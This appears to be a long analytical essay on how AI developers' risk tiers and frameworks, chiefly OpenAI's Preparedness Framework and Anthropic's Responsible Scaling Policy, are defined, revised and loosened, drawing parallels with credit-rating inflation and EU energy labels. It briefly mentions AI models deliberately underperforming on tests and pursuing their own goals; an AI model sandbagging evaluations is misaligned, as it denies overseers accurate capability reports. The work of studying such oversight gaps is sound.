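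Economists have long wondered why raters who measure quality in detail report it in only a few grades. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) offers one explanation based on profit. In its model, a certifier with no competitors makes the most money by revealing very little.

Suppose the values of goods are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and buyers can't tell the goods apart. A certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. If buyers assume that an uncertified good is worthless, every seller needs the certificate, and buyers pay $50 for a certified good because that is the average value. The certifier can charge each seller almost $50, even though buyers learn nothing from the certificate. If it reported exact values instead, its best fee would be $25, and only the better half of sellers would pay, so it would earn an average of $12.50 per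 seller.

Competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure in Lizzeri's model, whereas Skreta and Veldkamp found that it could make ratings worse. Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to what they will reveal, so a seller can't look at several results and hide the bad ones. His model fits licensed private certifiers better than a developer rating itself, since a developer has no certificate to sell. The model gives a reason to be wary of a single licensed certifier that reports only "pass".

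Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information Reliability and Welfare*, explain why a rating agency might use only a few wide grades. In their model, the agency cares about both issuers and investors. It wants to inflate ratings slightly, but would rather be accurate than inflate them a lot. On a fine scale, it would always add a notch or two, and investors would learn to subtract them. With a few wide grades, even the smallest inflation is large, so the agency often prefers to rate accurately.

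*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the more a rater wants to exaggerate, the fewer grades can be credible. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the rater wants readers to think each issuer is 10 points better than it is. At most two grades can be credible, with the threshold at 30. Readers take the lower grade to mean about 15 and the upper one about 65. A rater with an issuer at 29 wants readers to believe 39, which is slightly closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly gives the lower grade. If the rater wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, three grades could be credible, and if by 1 point, seven. With two grades, the upper one covers 70 of the 100 points, so even honest use of the scale gives 70% of issuers the favourable grade.

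This argument depends on why the rater wants to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel's rater cares only about what readers believe, and exaggerating by a whole grade would mislead them more than the rater wants. A developer near a threshold also cares about its obligations, and a whole-grade jump removes all of them at once, so the width of the tier makes exaggeration more attractive. I expect obligations to matter more than readers' beliefs for AI tiers, so this defence of coarse grades is weaker for them than for bonds.

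When certification is voluntary, coarse grades can give the public more information than exact scores because more sellers take part (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018, *Coarse Grades*). Suppose quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100, each point is worth $1, and certification costs $40. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply, and the public learns only that the other 80% did not. If the certifier instead reports only whether a seller meets a pass mark of 50, everyone above 50 applies, because a pass raises the price from $25 to $75. The public's typical error in judging quality falls from about 21 points to 14.

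This result matters for the parts of AI oversight that are still voluntary, such as inviting outside reviewers. A developer might refuse a review that leads to a published score but accept one that leads to a tier. Once a law makes assessment compulsory, there is much less reason to withhold the scores. Regulators could then keep a few tiers for assigning obligations and have developers publish the underlying scores, which would reduce compression without adding thresholds.

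### When rules reward a grade

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models what happens when regulators favour highly rated bonds. Without such rules, an agency can charge for a high rating only if investors learn something from it, so it has to spend money investigating issuers. With the rules, investors also gain just from holding a highly rated bond. A modest regulatory benefit can make ratings more or less informative, but it always increases the number of high ratings. If the benefit is large enough, the agency stops investigating and sells high ratings for their regulatory value alone, and investors buy the bonds even though they know this.

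Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, measured the regulatory value of a credit rating. The rating agency DBRS was already publishing ratings when the SEC recognised it in 2003, so the recognition gave investors no new information about the companies it rated. Afterwards, a company's borrowing costs fell by about 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which its DBRS rating exceeded its ratings from other agencies. The effect was larger around the line between investment and speculative grade.

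Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2018), in *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, studied the SEC's original decision in 1975 to base rules on the ratings of recognised agencies. Issuers rated after the decision defaulted more often than issuers given the same rating before it. The paper concludes that the rules inflated ratings by giving the agencies market power. This is hard to prove, because the agencies had also just switched to charging issuers. Still, this study and the DBRS evidence together make a reasonable case that attaching legal benefits to grades adds to the pressure for favourable ones.

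### California and the European Union

California and the EU have given legal weight to tiers that AI developers define for themselves, whereas American bond regulators relied on grades from outside agencies.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can check a promise to act when a model finds 20 serious flaws more easily than a promise to act when it finds "many", so a developer that makes the vaguer promise faces much less risk. The law therefore makes a precise threshold harder to ignore, but also riskier for a developer to write.

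The EU's Code of Practice requires measurable tiers and a safety margin that allows for uncertainty. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which carries large fines.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. The company calls its cybersecurity tiers measurable, but Tier 2 contains no numbers and depends on phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and "reasonably hardened targets". It describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and has published no levels for harmful manipulation.

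OpenAI may also have run out of tiers in cybersecurity. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. But Astra meets the Critical threshold, which closely matches Tier 3, the highest on OpenAI's legal scale. Unless OpenAI interprets the same words differently in the two documents, it needs a Tier 4. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

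Under the Code, a developer also faces lighter requirements for a model it judges "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Most importantly, it does not have to use independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. To qualify, the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the earlier model's, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The earlier model must have gone through the Code's full process or been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025.

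Comparing a model with a reference model saves work on minor updates and frees scarce assessors for new models. The Code guards against gradual drift by requiring a reference model that meets its conditions. If matching the previous model were enough, ten negligible increases could add up to a large one. The weakness is that the developer runs the comparison. Lightweight benchmarks may miss a new ability, and if the reference model's own rating was too favourable, later models' ratings can be too. Under a similar OpenAI rule, models that the company makes by compressing or adjusting one it has already placed below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

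### Two thresholds, word by word

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity offers two routes, the first through unknown flaws and the second through new kinds of attack.

| OpenAI's wording | What someone has to decide | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented" | Which tools the model gets and how much computing it may use | Some |
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Whether an attack on a previously unknown flaw counts if it works one time in fifty | Some |
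| "of all severity levels" | Whether the model must find minor flaws as well as grave ones | Some |
| "many" | Whether five systems are enough, or fifty | A lot |
| "hardened" | How well defended a system must be | A lot |
| "real-world critical systems" | Whether a web browser counts, or only something like a power grid | A lot |
| "without human intervention" | Whether a person may choose the target or restart a stuck model | Some |
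| "end-to-end novel strategies" | How far an attack must differ from known ones | A lot |
| "high level desired goal" | How much detail the instruction may contain | Some |

A model must meet six conditions to qualify as Critical by the first route, from working exploits to the absence of human help. If each condition were 80% likely to hold, independently of the others, the model would have only a 26% chance of meeting all six. In practice the conditions overlap, so the chance would be higher, but a lenient committee can still rule out the first route by finding one condition the model fails. The second route has the opposite effect, because it gives a strict committee another way to reach Critical.

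When OpenAI announced Astra's designation, it used simpler language than the formal threshold, describing a model that can attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Read literally, this allows occasional human help, which the formal threshold doesn't. The announcement also leaves out severity levels and the requirement that the systems be critical. This wording may only have been a summary for the public, but a company that used it as the threshold would designate more models as Critical.

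Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains more numbers and can also be crossed in two ways. A model crosses it if Anthropic determines either that the model could replace the company's researchers or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

| Anthropic's wording | What someone has to decide | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers | Whether the model must also choose projects and manage people | A lot |
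| "competitive costs" | Whether the model costs no more than five times as much | Little |
| "observe or expect" | How far to trust a forecast | A lot |
| "double the rate of progress" | How to measure progress in AI capabilities as a whole | A lot |
| The rate "we'd expect" without significant AI help | What would have happened in a world nobody can observe | A lot |
| "fastest rate of extended progress" | Which past period of at least three model generations to use | Some |
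| "plausible" and "substantially attributable" | How much of the change is due to automation rather than more staff or computing | A lot |
| "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | Where the trend will go next | A lot |

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two ordinary years of progress in one. If models normally improved each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase (nine times nine). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this. But Anthropic doesn't specify how to measure progress, which limits the usefulness of the exact factor.

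Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on the comparison with past progress. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the usual rate of progress, but research done by AI keeps it at normal. AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, but the model stays below the threshold because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic confirms this reading. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady trend might just continue. The reasoning makes sense for that purpose, but a model that had already doubled the pace of research would still get the more favourable rating.

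OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement differs from Anthropic's. One way to meet it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that for several months. A company that had doubled its pace of improvement might meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, so a reader can't compare the two companies' ratings without comparing their definitions.

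Making every word exact has drawbacks. A threshold of 20 exploits would give a developer a reason to stop testing at 19, and it might soon be out of date. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 partly because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required. A developer could keep the general wording and, before testing each model, publish what it will take "many" or "hardened" to mean. Its staff could still change their minds later, but they would have to explain why.

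### Numerical thresholds

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that thresholds across the industry are "rarely quantitative", so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the nine had published safety frameworks, and their grades in this area ranged from B− for Anthropic to D for xAI, with OpenAI at C+. The report urges Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds more measurable and tie them to levels of risk.

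Anthropic's and OpenAI's research thresholds do contain numbers, so "rarely quantitative" is slightly unfair to them. But those numbers describe how fast AI progresses, while the institute wants thresholds for risk.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe tiers that a developer assigns by estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Nuclear power and aviation already set safety targets this way. The method would make developers consider who might misuse a model and how well potential victims could defend themselves, as well as what the model can do. It would also show how much each safeguard was supposed to reduce the risk.

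Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the best place to start. Specialists have years of data on ordinary attacks, organisations already report many incidents, and the paper expects AI to cause small, observable harms before large ones. Loss of control is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary widely, and damage to fundamental rights or to public information may be impossible to quantify. When estimates are too uncertain, they recommend building tiers around carefully chosen scenarios, with partial versions of a scenario marking the lower tiers. They would rely on capability tests alone only as a last resort.

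Estimates of expected harm can be very uncertain. Suppose a developer estimates expected deaths from a biological attack by multiplying four numbers: how many groups would try, how many would use the model, how much it would raise their chance of success, and how many people an attack would kill. If each number could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine, which is enough to move a model across most of a tenfold tier. A developer could also get a favourable tier without obvious distortion, since choosing each number 30% lower would cut the estimate by about three-quarters.

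Credit ratings also had numerical thresholds, and the agency that Griffin and Tang studied missed its own published limit on nearly all its AAA tranches. Publishing the number didn't make the agency meet its standard, but it let outsiders prove the failure. If an AI rating rested on four published estimates, critics could likewise challenge each one separately, which would be easier than disproving a judgment about "meaningful assistance".

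A threshold can also be a number for something easier to measure than risk. OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should exceed people's abilities in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. It hasn't said what the exact threshold should be. Developers could measure perplexity quite precisely if they agreed on the text to test. But two models that predict text equally well can differ in how dangerous they are, so perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to investigate a model than for choosing its tier.

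### Who has to prove what

Any threshold, numerical or not, needs a rule for uncertain cases. Suppose a test estimates how far a model is from the line, with a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. Under rule A, the developer moves the model to the higher-risk tier if the estimate is above the line. Under rule B, the developer moves it up unless the estimate is at least 1.64 units below the line. A developer using rule B assumes a model is dangerous until they can rule that out, and leaves a model exactly at the line in the lower tier only 5% of the time.

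| Model's true position | Moved up under rule A | Moved up under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 above the line | 69% | 98% |
| At the line | 50% | 95% |
| 1 below | 16% | 74% |
| 2 below | 2% | 36% |
| 3 below | 0.1% | 9% |

A model 0.5 units above the threshold gets a favourable rating 31% of the time under rule A and about 2% of the time under rule B. But rule B also produces many more false alarms, placing a model 1 unit below the threshold in the higher tier 74% of the time, compared with 16% under rule A.

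Without other evidence about the model, rule B is the right choice for someone who thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the possible harm is thousands of deaths, 19 seems low. The developer bears all the consequences of false alarms, but most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. A developer that considered only the consequences for itself would therefore choose a narrower margin than the public would.

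The two rules also give developers different incentives to test well. Under rule A, a model 0.5 units above the line gets a favourable rating 31% of the time, but 40% if the test is twice as noisy. Under rule B, the margin grows with the error, so poor tests hurt the developer. Halving the error shrinks the margin to 0.82 units and cuts the chance of a false alarm for a model 1 unit below the line from 74% to 36%. The developer still gains by understating its test's error. If it used the 0.82 margin when the error was 1 unit, it would fail to flag a model 0.5 units above the line 9% of the time.

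The companies' wording mixes these rules. Anthropic considers its research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two routes applies, which is closer to rule A. In 2024 it required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which is closer to rule B. When the company said in February that it was getting harder to rule thresholds out confidently, it was describing models that had reached the range where the two rules give different ratings.

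OpenAI says it uses "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size. It has sometimes applied rule B, as with Astra in August. It also notes that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. A high score on these tests therefore leaves the question open, and the choice of rule can then decide the tier. For models that may deliberately underperform in tests, OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests either a testing method that overcomes this or a conservative upper estimate of the model's actual capabilities.

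Safety margins have to cover systematic error as well as random error, because tests usually underestimate what AI models can do. If the test in the example scored models 1 unit too low on average, rule A would miss the model 0.5 units above the line 69% of the time, and rule B would miss it 13% of the time. To restore rule B's original protection, the developer would have to widen the safety margin from 1.64 to 2.64 units.

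A model can also improve between tests. To allow for this, Anthropic's first policy set a buffer: tests should warn the company while a model still needed about six times more effective computing (computing power adjusted for better methods) to reach a threshold. The protection this gave depended on how quickly capabilities grew. If six times more computing would move a model by 2 units, a test that gave the alarm 2 units early would miss a model already at the threshold only 2% of the time. If it would move the model by just 1 unit, the alarm would come 1 unit early, and the test would miss such a model 16% of the time. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one confidently. It had relied on observation and rough predictions.

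A margin sized for test error is too small to cover later growth as well. If a model is 1 unit below the line when the developer tests it and will reach the line before the next test, Rule B gives it a favourable rating 26% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would again need a margin of 2.64 units, which would also place 36% of the models that were 3 units below the line in the higher risk tier.

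## How tier definitions and obligations have been rewritten

A developer that rewrites a tier can give a model a more favourable rating than it would have received a year earlier, even if the developer measures the model accurately and leaves a sensible margin for error. In 2023, OpenAI's rules classed a model as Critical if it could, entirely on its own, find and confirm a way to get the same results from half the computing. By 2025, a model had to do much more to be classed as Critical. A company can also keep a threshold but change what it must do when a model crosses it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's rules required any of its models that doubled the pace of AI progress to have security strong enough to keep hostile states from stealing it. Anthropic now only recommends such security to the industry as a whole.

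After either change, a rating can still fit the evidence under the rules in force at the time, so neither is rating inflation in the strict sense. But someone who compares ratings from different years will underestimate how much the danger has grown.

### OpenAI's two meanings of "Critical"

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) issued as a beta, had four risk levels, from low to critical, and covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In each area OpenAI scored a model twice, without its safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The score without safeguards mainly determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft.

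In 2025 OpenAI dropped the second score, and High and Critical now describe what a model can do before safeguards.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the deciding label measures | Risk left after safeguards | Capability before safeguards |
| When OpenAI may release a model | At medium or lower | At any level, with sufficient safeguards |
| When it may develop a model further | At high or lower | At Critical, only with sufficient safeguards |
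| What "Critical" means | Too dangerous to develop further, even with its safeguards | Dangerous enough to need safeguards during development |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously ruling out anything above "medium risk". But the new rating is measured before safeguards are applied, while the old limit applied to the score after them. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could already release a model with high raw capabilities if safeguards brought its score down to medium. So the release of Astra at Critical doesn't mean that OpenAI sold a model it would once have refused to develop. Under the old rules, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra tested no higher than medium with safeguards in place before releasing it.

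That was a demanding test, and OpenAI now calls the method behind it "flawed", with some justification. Repeating a hacking test on the safeguarded model shows whether the model refuses to help, but not whether monitors would catch an attacker or identity checks would keep one out. The new method can take all of these into account. But OpenAI also loosened its commitment by replacing a fixed limit on the remaining risk with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the requirements as stronger, although the framework's examples of safeguards and tests are only illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible but not "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance.

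OpenAI also changed what a model has to do to reach each level.

| Area | Rule in 2023 | Rule in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Attacks on unknown flaws in all software | Attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems | Tightened |
| Biology, High | Included helping an expert create any new kind of threat | Covers only help for novices with known threats | Loosened |
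| Biology, Critical | Included enabling anyone at all to create a known threat | Such a model is only High | Loosened |
| AI research, Critical | Included finding a twofold efficiency gain alone | Requires a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast for months | Loosened |
| Copying itself or escaping | Critical | No threshold, only further research | Loosened |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Four levels | No threshold, only further research | Loosened |
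| Persuasion | Four levels | Outside the framework | Loosened |

The cybersecurity change matters most in practice, because hardly any model could have met the old wording if it were read literally. If OpenAI had kept the phrase "all software projects", it could have argued that Astra did not meet that criterion for Critical.

OpenAI says it made the removals because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and because its analysis of how a self-copying model could cause severe harm is not yet mature. It also argues that persuasion needs solutions from society as a whole and doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. It now relies on product rules for persuasion, such as a ban on political campaigning. These rules may suit ordinary propaganda, but they look inadequate for the old Critical level, which described a model that could persuade almost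 anyone to act against their own interests. Harmful manipulation has since returned as a heading in OpenAI's legal framework, though still without levels.

Dropping the "low" and "medium" tiers changed little about what OpenAI had to do, but it made the scale less detailed. Readers could once see a model move from low to medium, for example when it began to save skilled hackers more than half their time. Now the model would be classed as below High both before and after that change.

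OpenAI also weakened two promises about checking the scores. In 2023 it said it would test versions specially trained for each kind of misuse and have independent third parties audit the results. In the 2025 framework, it mentions such training only as an example for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it plans to release. It promises outside evaluations when it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

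### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, including four times between April and July 2026. The judgements in the last column apply to each change on its own.

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive independently leads to more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Loosened |
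| 2.0 | Maximum time between full rounds of tests rises from three months to six | Loosened |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightened |
| 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment and lower research threshold end | Loosened |
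| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals begin | Tightened |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarified, in the favourable direction |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress doesn't cross the research threshold, even if AI is what keeps it steady | Clarified, in the favourable direction |

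Version 2.2 used little more than a footnote to narrow ASL-3, the security standard meant to prevent most attackers from stealing a model's weights. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now also excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard still required protection against theft by employees without such access, who would find it much harder. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

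Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said that a technique for getting past the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft was, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it doesn't show that insider theft is a small risk, because a single employee could give everyone an unguarded copy by publishing the weights. Anthropic openly recorded the change and its reasons, but called it a "minor revision". Someone who knew only that Opus 4 met ASL-3 wouldn't have known that the standard had just become easier to meet.

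Version 3.3 probably raised the level of expertise a model needs to cross the threshold for novel weapons, but it lowered the scale of damage required. Previously, a model had to be able to significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now it has to be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon, however, only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it. A model without that expertise could therefore drop below the threshold, while one that had fallen short only on the scale of possible harm could now cross it.

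### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show the model was far enough below it. If it couldn't provide the required ASL-3 safeguards in time, it could use temporary measures that gave equal assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the strongest of these steps only rarely.

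Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Protection against theft by states moved to the second list.

The rewrite also abolished the lower of two thresholds for automated research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on much the same subject, so the immediate effect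 was small. Still, the timing is consistent with a company wanting to avoid an unfavourable rating, as well as with one that had found its threshold unworkable.

Anthropic explained that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finish, developers have more powerful models. Under the old policy, though, Anthropic had to assume that a model had crossed a threshold when in doubt. Ambiguity explains why Anthropic's findings failed to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it is a weaker reason to relax Anthropic's own obligations.

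Anthropic's other, stronger argument is that if a careful developer pauses while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to require government help. Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. But it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

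*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, reports a further justification for removing the promise to pause. Because crossing a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. In the terms used earlier, a promise to pause makes the gain from inflating, *g*, very large. Removing the promise weakens the obligations but could lead the company to rate its models more honestly.

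Later events fit this argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the remaining research threshold. Anthropic based this finding on the progress it expected, and said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required at least security against states. Under version 3.4, the company must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and test its models more systematically for dangerous aims. No one can know whether Anthropic would have made the same finding under the old rules. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though its framework required a halt in development at that tier, so heavy consequences don't always prevent an unfavourable rating.

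Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it won't keep, and they value the Risk Reports. But they also think Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the commitment to pause. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning, while a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and then justifies release will attract less attention. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and it could also have made promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the most capable models.

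Others object mainly to the broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. The commitment was always less firm than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. The footnote is only a partial defence, since Williams and Freund note that many people took the commitment as binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

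Anthropic has since held back models without being obliged to. On 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Anthropic's chief executive writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026). Under Version 3.0, Anthropic went from being required to do so to doing so by choice. The pause shows that Anthropic is willing, but it covers only release, whereas the old rule also covered training, and the company can end the pause whenever it chooses.

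### If a competitor goes ahead

Both companies have rules for a competitor that takes fewer precautions. Anthropic's have changed the most.

| Rule | When it applies | What the company may or must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | AI must help with the defence |
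| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A competitor crosses a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | May lower its required safeguards | Must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a competitor has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards | Must announce it, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor |
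| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors can make a strong case for safety | Must delay until its own case is strong enough | Needs clear or strong evidence about competitors |

OpenAI's rule was stricter than Anthropic's at the time. It required OpenAI to confirm what had happened before acting, while Anthropic could act on a forecast about a competitor. OpenAI's rule also set a minimum, which Anthropic's footnote did not.

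The floor limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. If all three followed OpenAI's rule, each could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could argue that its own drop added little to the danger the fourth had already created, even though the three drops together might add a lot. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if each company took the others' likely reactions into account.

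Anthropic's old rule required strong safeguards but let the company weaken them if competitors did less. Its new rule starts with more modest promises and requires more only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful. The second condition fails if even one competitor close to the frontier is careless, and the first is unlikely to be met because OpenAI's best public model is close behind Anthropic's. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It does promise to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

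None of these rules changes a model's label, but OpenAI must announce that it is using its rule, and Anthropic must discuss its competitors in the Risk Report if it justifies going ahead partly by the risk those competitors create.

### Two rescalings in the open

Rating scales in other fields have also needed rewriting. Moody's long graded the bonds of American states, cities and counties on a separate scale that was much harsher than the one for companies. From 1970 to 2009, about 0.03% of investment-grade municipal borrowers defaulted within five years, compared with about 0.97% of companies rated investment grade. A city and a company with the same grade carried very different risks, and officials complained that the harsh grades made their borrowing more expensive.

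In March 2010 Moody's announced that it would move municipal ratings to its global scale. It explained in advance how the old grades would translate into new ones for each type of borrower, then converted about 70,000 ratings in April and May. Many rose by one to three notches. California's rating went from Baa1 to A1 during a budget crisis. Moody's stressed that these were not upgrades and that its opinion of the borrowers' finances hadn't changed.

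The economists Manuel Adelino, Igor Cunha and Miguel Ferreira found that local governments whose ratings rose under the new grades could borrow more cheaply and spent more. Investors and their rules depended on the letter grades, so even a fully explained relabelling changed who could borrow and at what price. Similarly, if an AI developer openly raised a threshold, the obligations above it would no longer apply to models that fell below the new threshold, even if the developer explained the change well.

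The European Union rescaled its energy labels in the opposite direction. The labels originally ran from A for the most efficient appliances to G for the least, and the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A as appliances improved. By 2017 more than 90% of the fridges and washing machines sold were in these three classes, and the added classes made this compression harder to notice. A shopper could buy an A+ fridge without realising that it was among the least efficient on sale.

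In March 2021 the EU returned to A-to-G energy labels for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, with much stricter requirements. Many appliances labelled A+++ became B, C or D. EU law requires regulators to set the new A class at a level they expect no product to meet at first and most products to need at least ten years to meet. They must also consider another rescaling once 30% of products sold are in class A, or half are in A and B.

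Manufacturers don't decide when that point comes, whereas AI developers choose when to revise their own scales. An empty class would also be useful for AI, but at the worst end of the scale, because models move into the worst tier as they improve. Anthropic deliberately left its highest safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later, and then dropped them from its plans before any model reached them.

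### What makes a revision traceable

A reader can follow a change of scale if the rater announces it beforehand, explains how the old grades correspond to the new ones, and re-rates earlier cases. Moody's did all three. The EU couldn't offer an exact conversion because it had also changed some of the tests, so manufacturers had to re-rate their products. For about four months before the switch, they supplied new appliances with both the old and new labels.

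AI developers do best at announcing changes, though they rarely do so in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists twelve changes, most with at least a brief explanation. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and logs each revision. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* begins with the changes since the previous report, including the new thresholds. Until version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect, but it may now publish on the same day. Its version list links to marked-up comparisons for most of the small revisions but not for version 3.0, the largest. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table of old and new rules would be a better choice. Williams and Freund had to work out much of that comparison themselves.

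Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Anthropic's version 3.0 re-rates earlier models under the new definitions, so readers can't tell whether a change in rating would reflect a model's capabilities or the new definition. The simplest remedy would be for developers to rate their newest model under both the old and new definitions when they change a threshold, and publish both results. This would take little extra testing, since most of the evidence would be the same. In November, for example, Anthropic could have said whether the progress it expected also met the research threshold from version 2.2, and what that version would have required.

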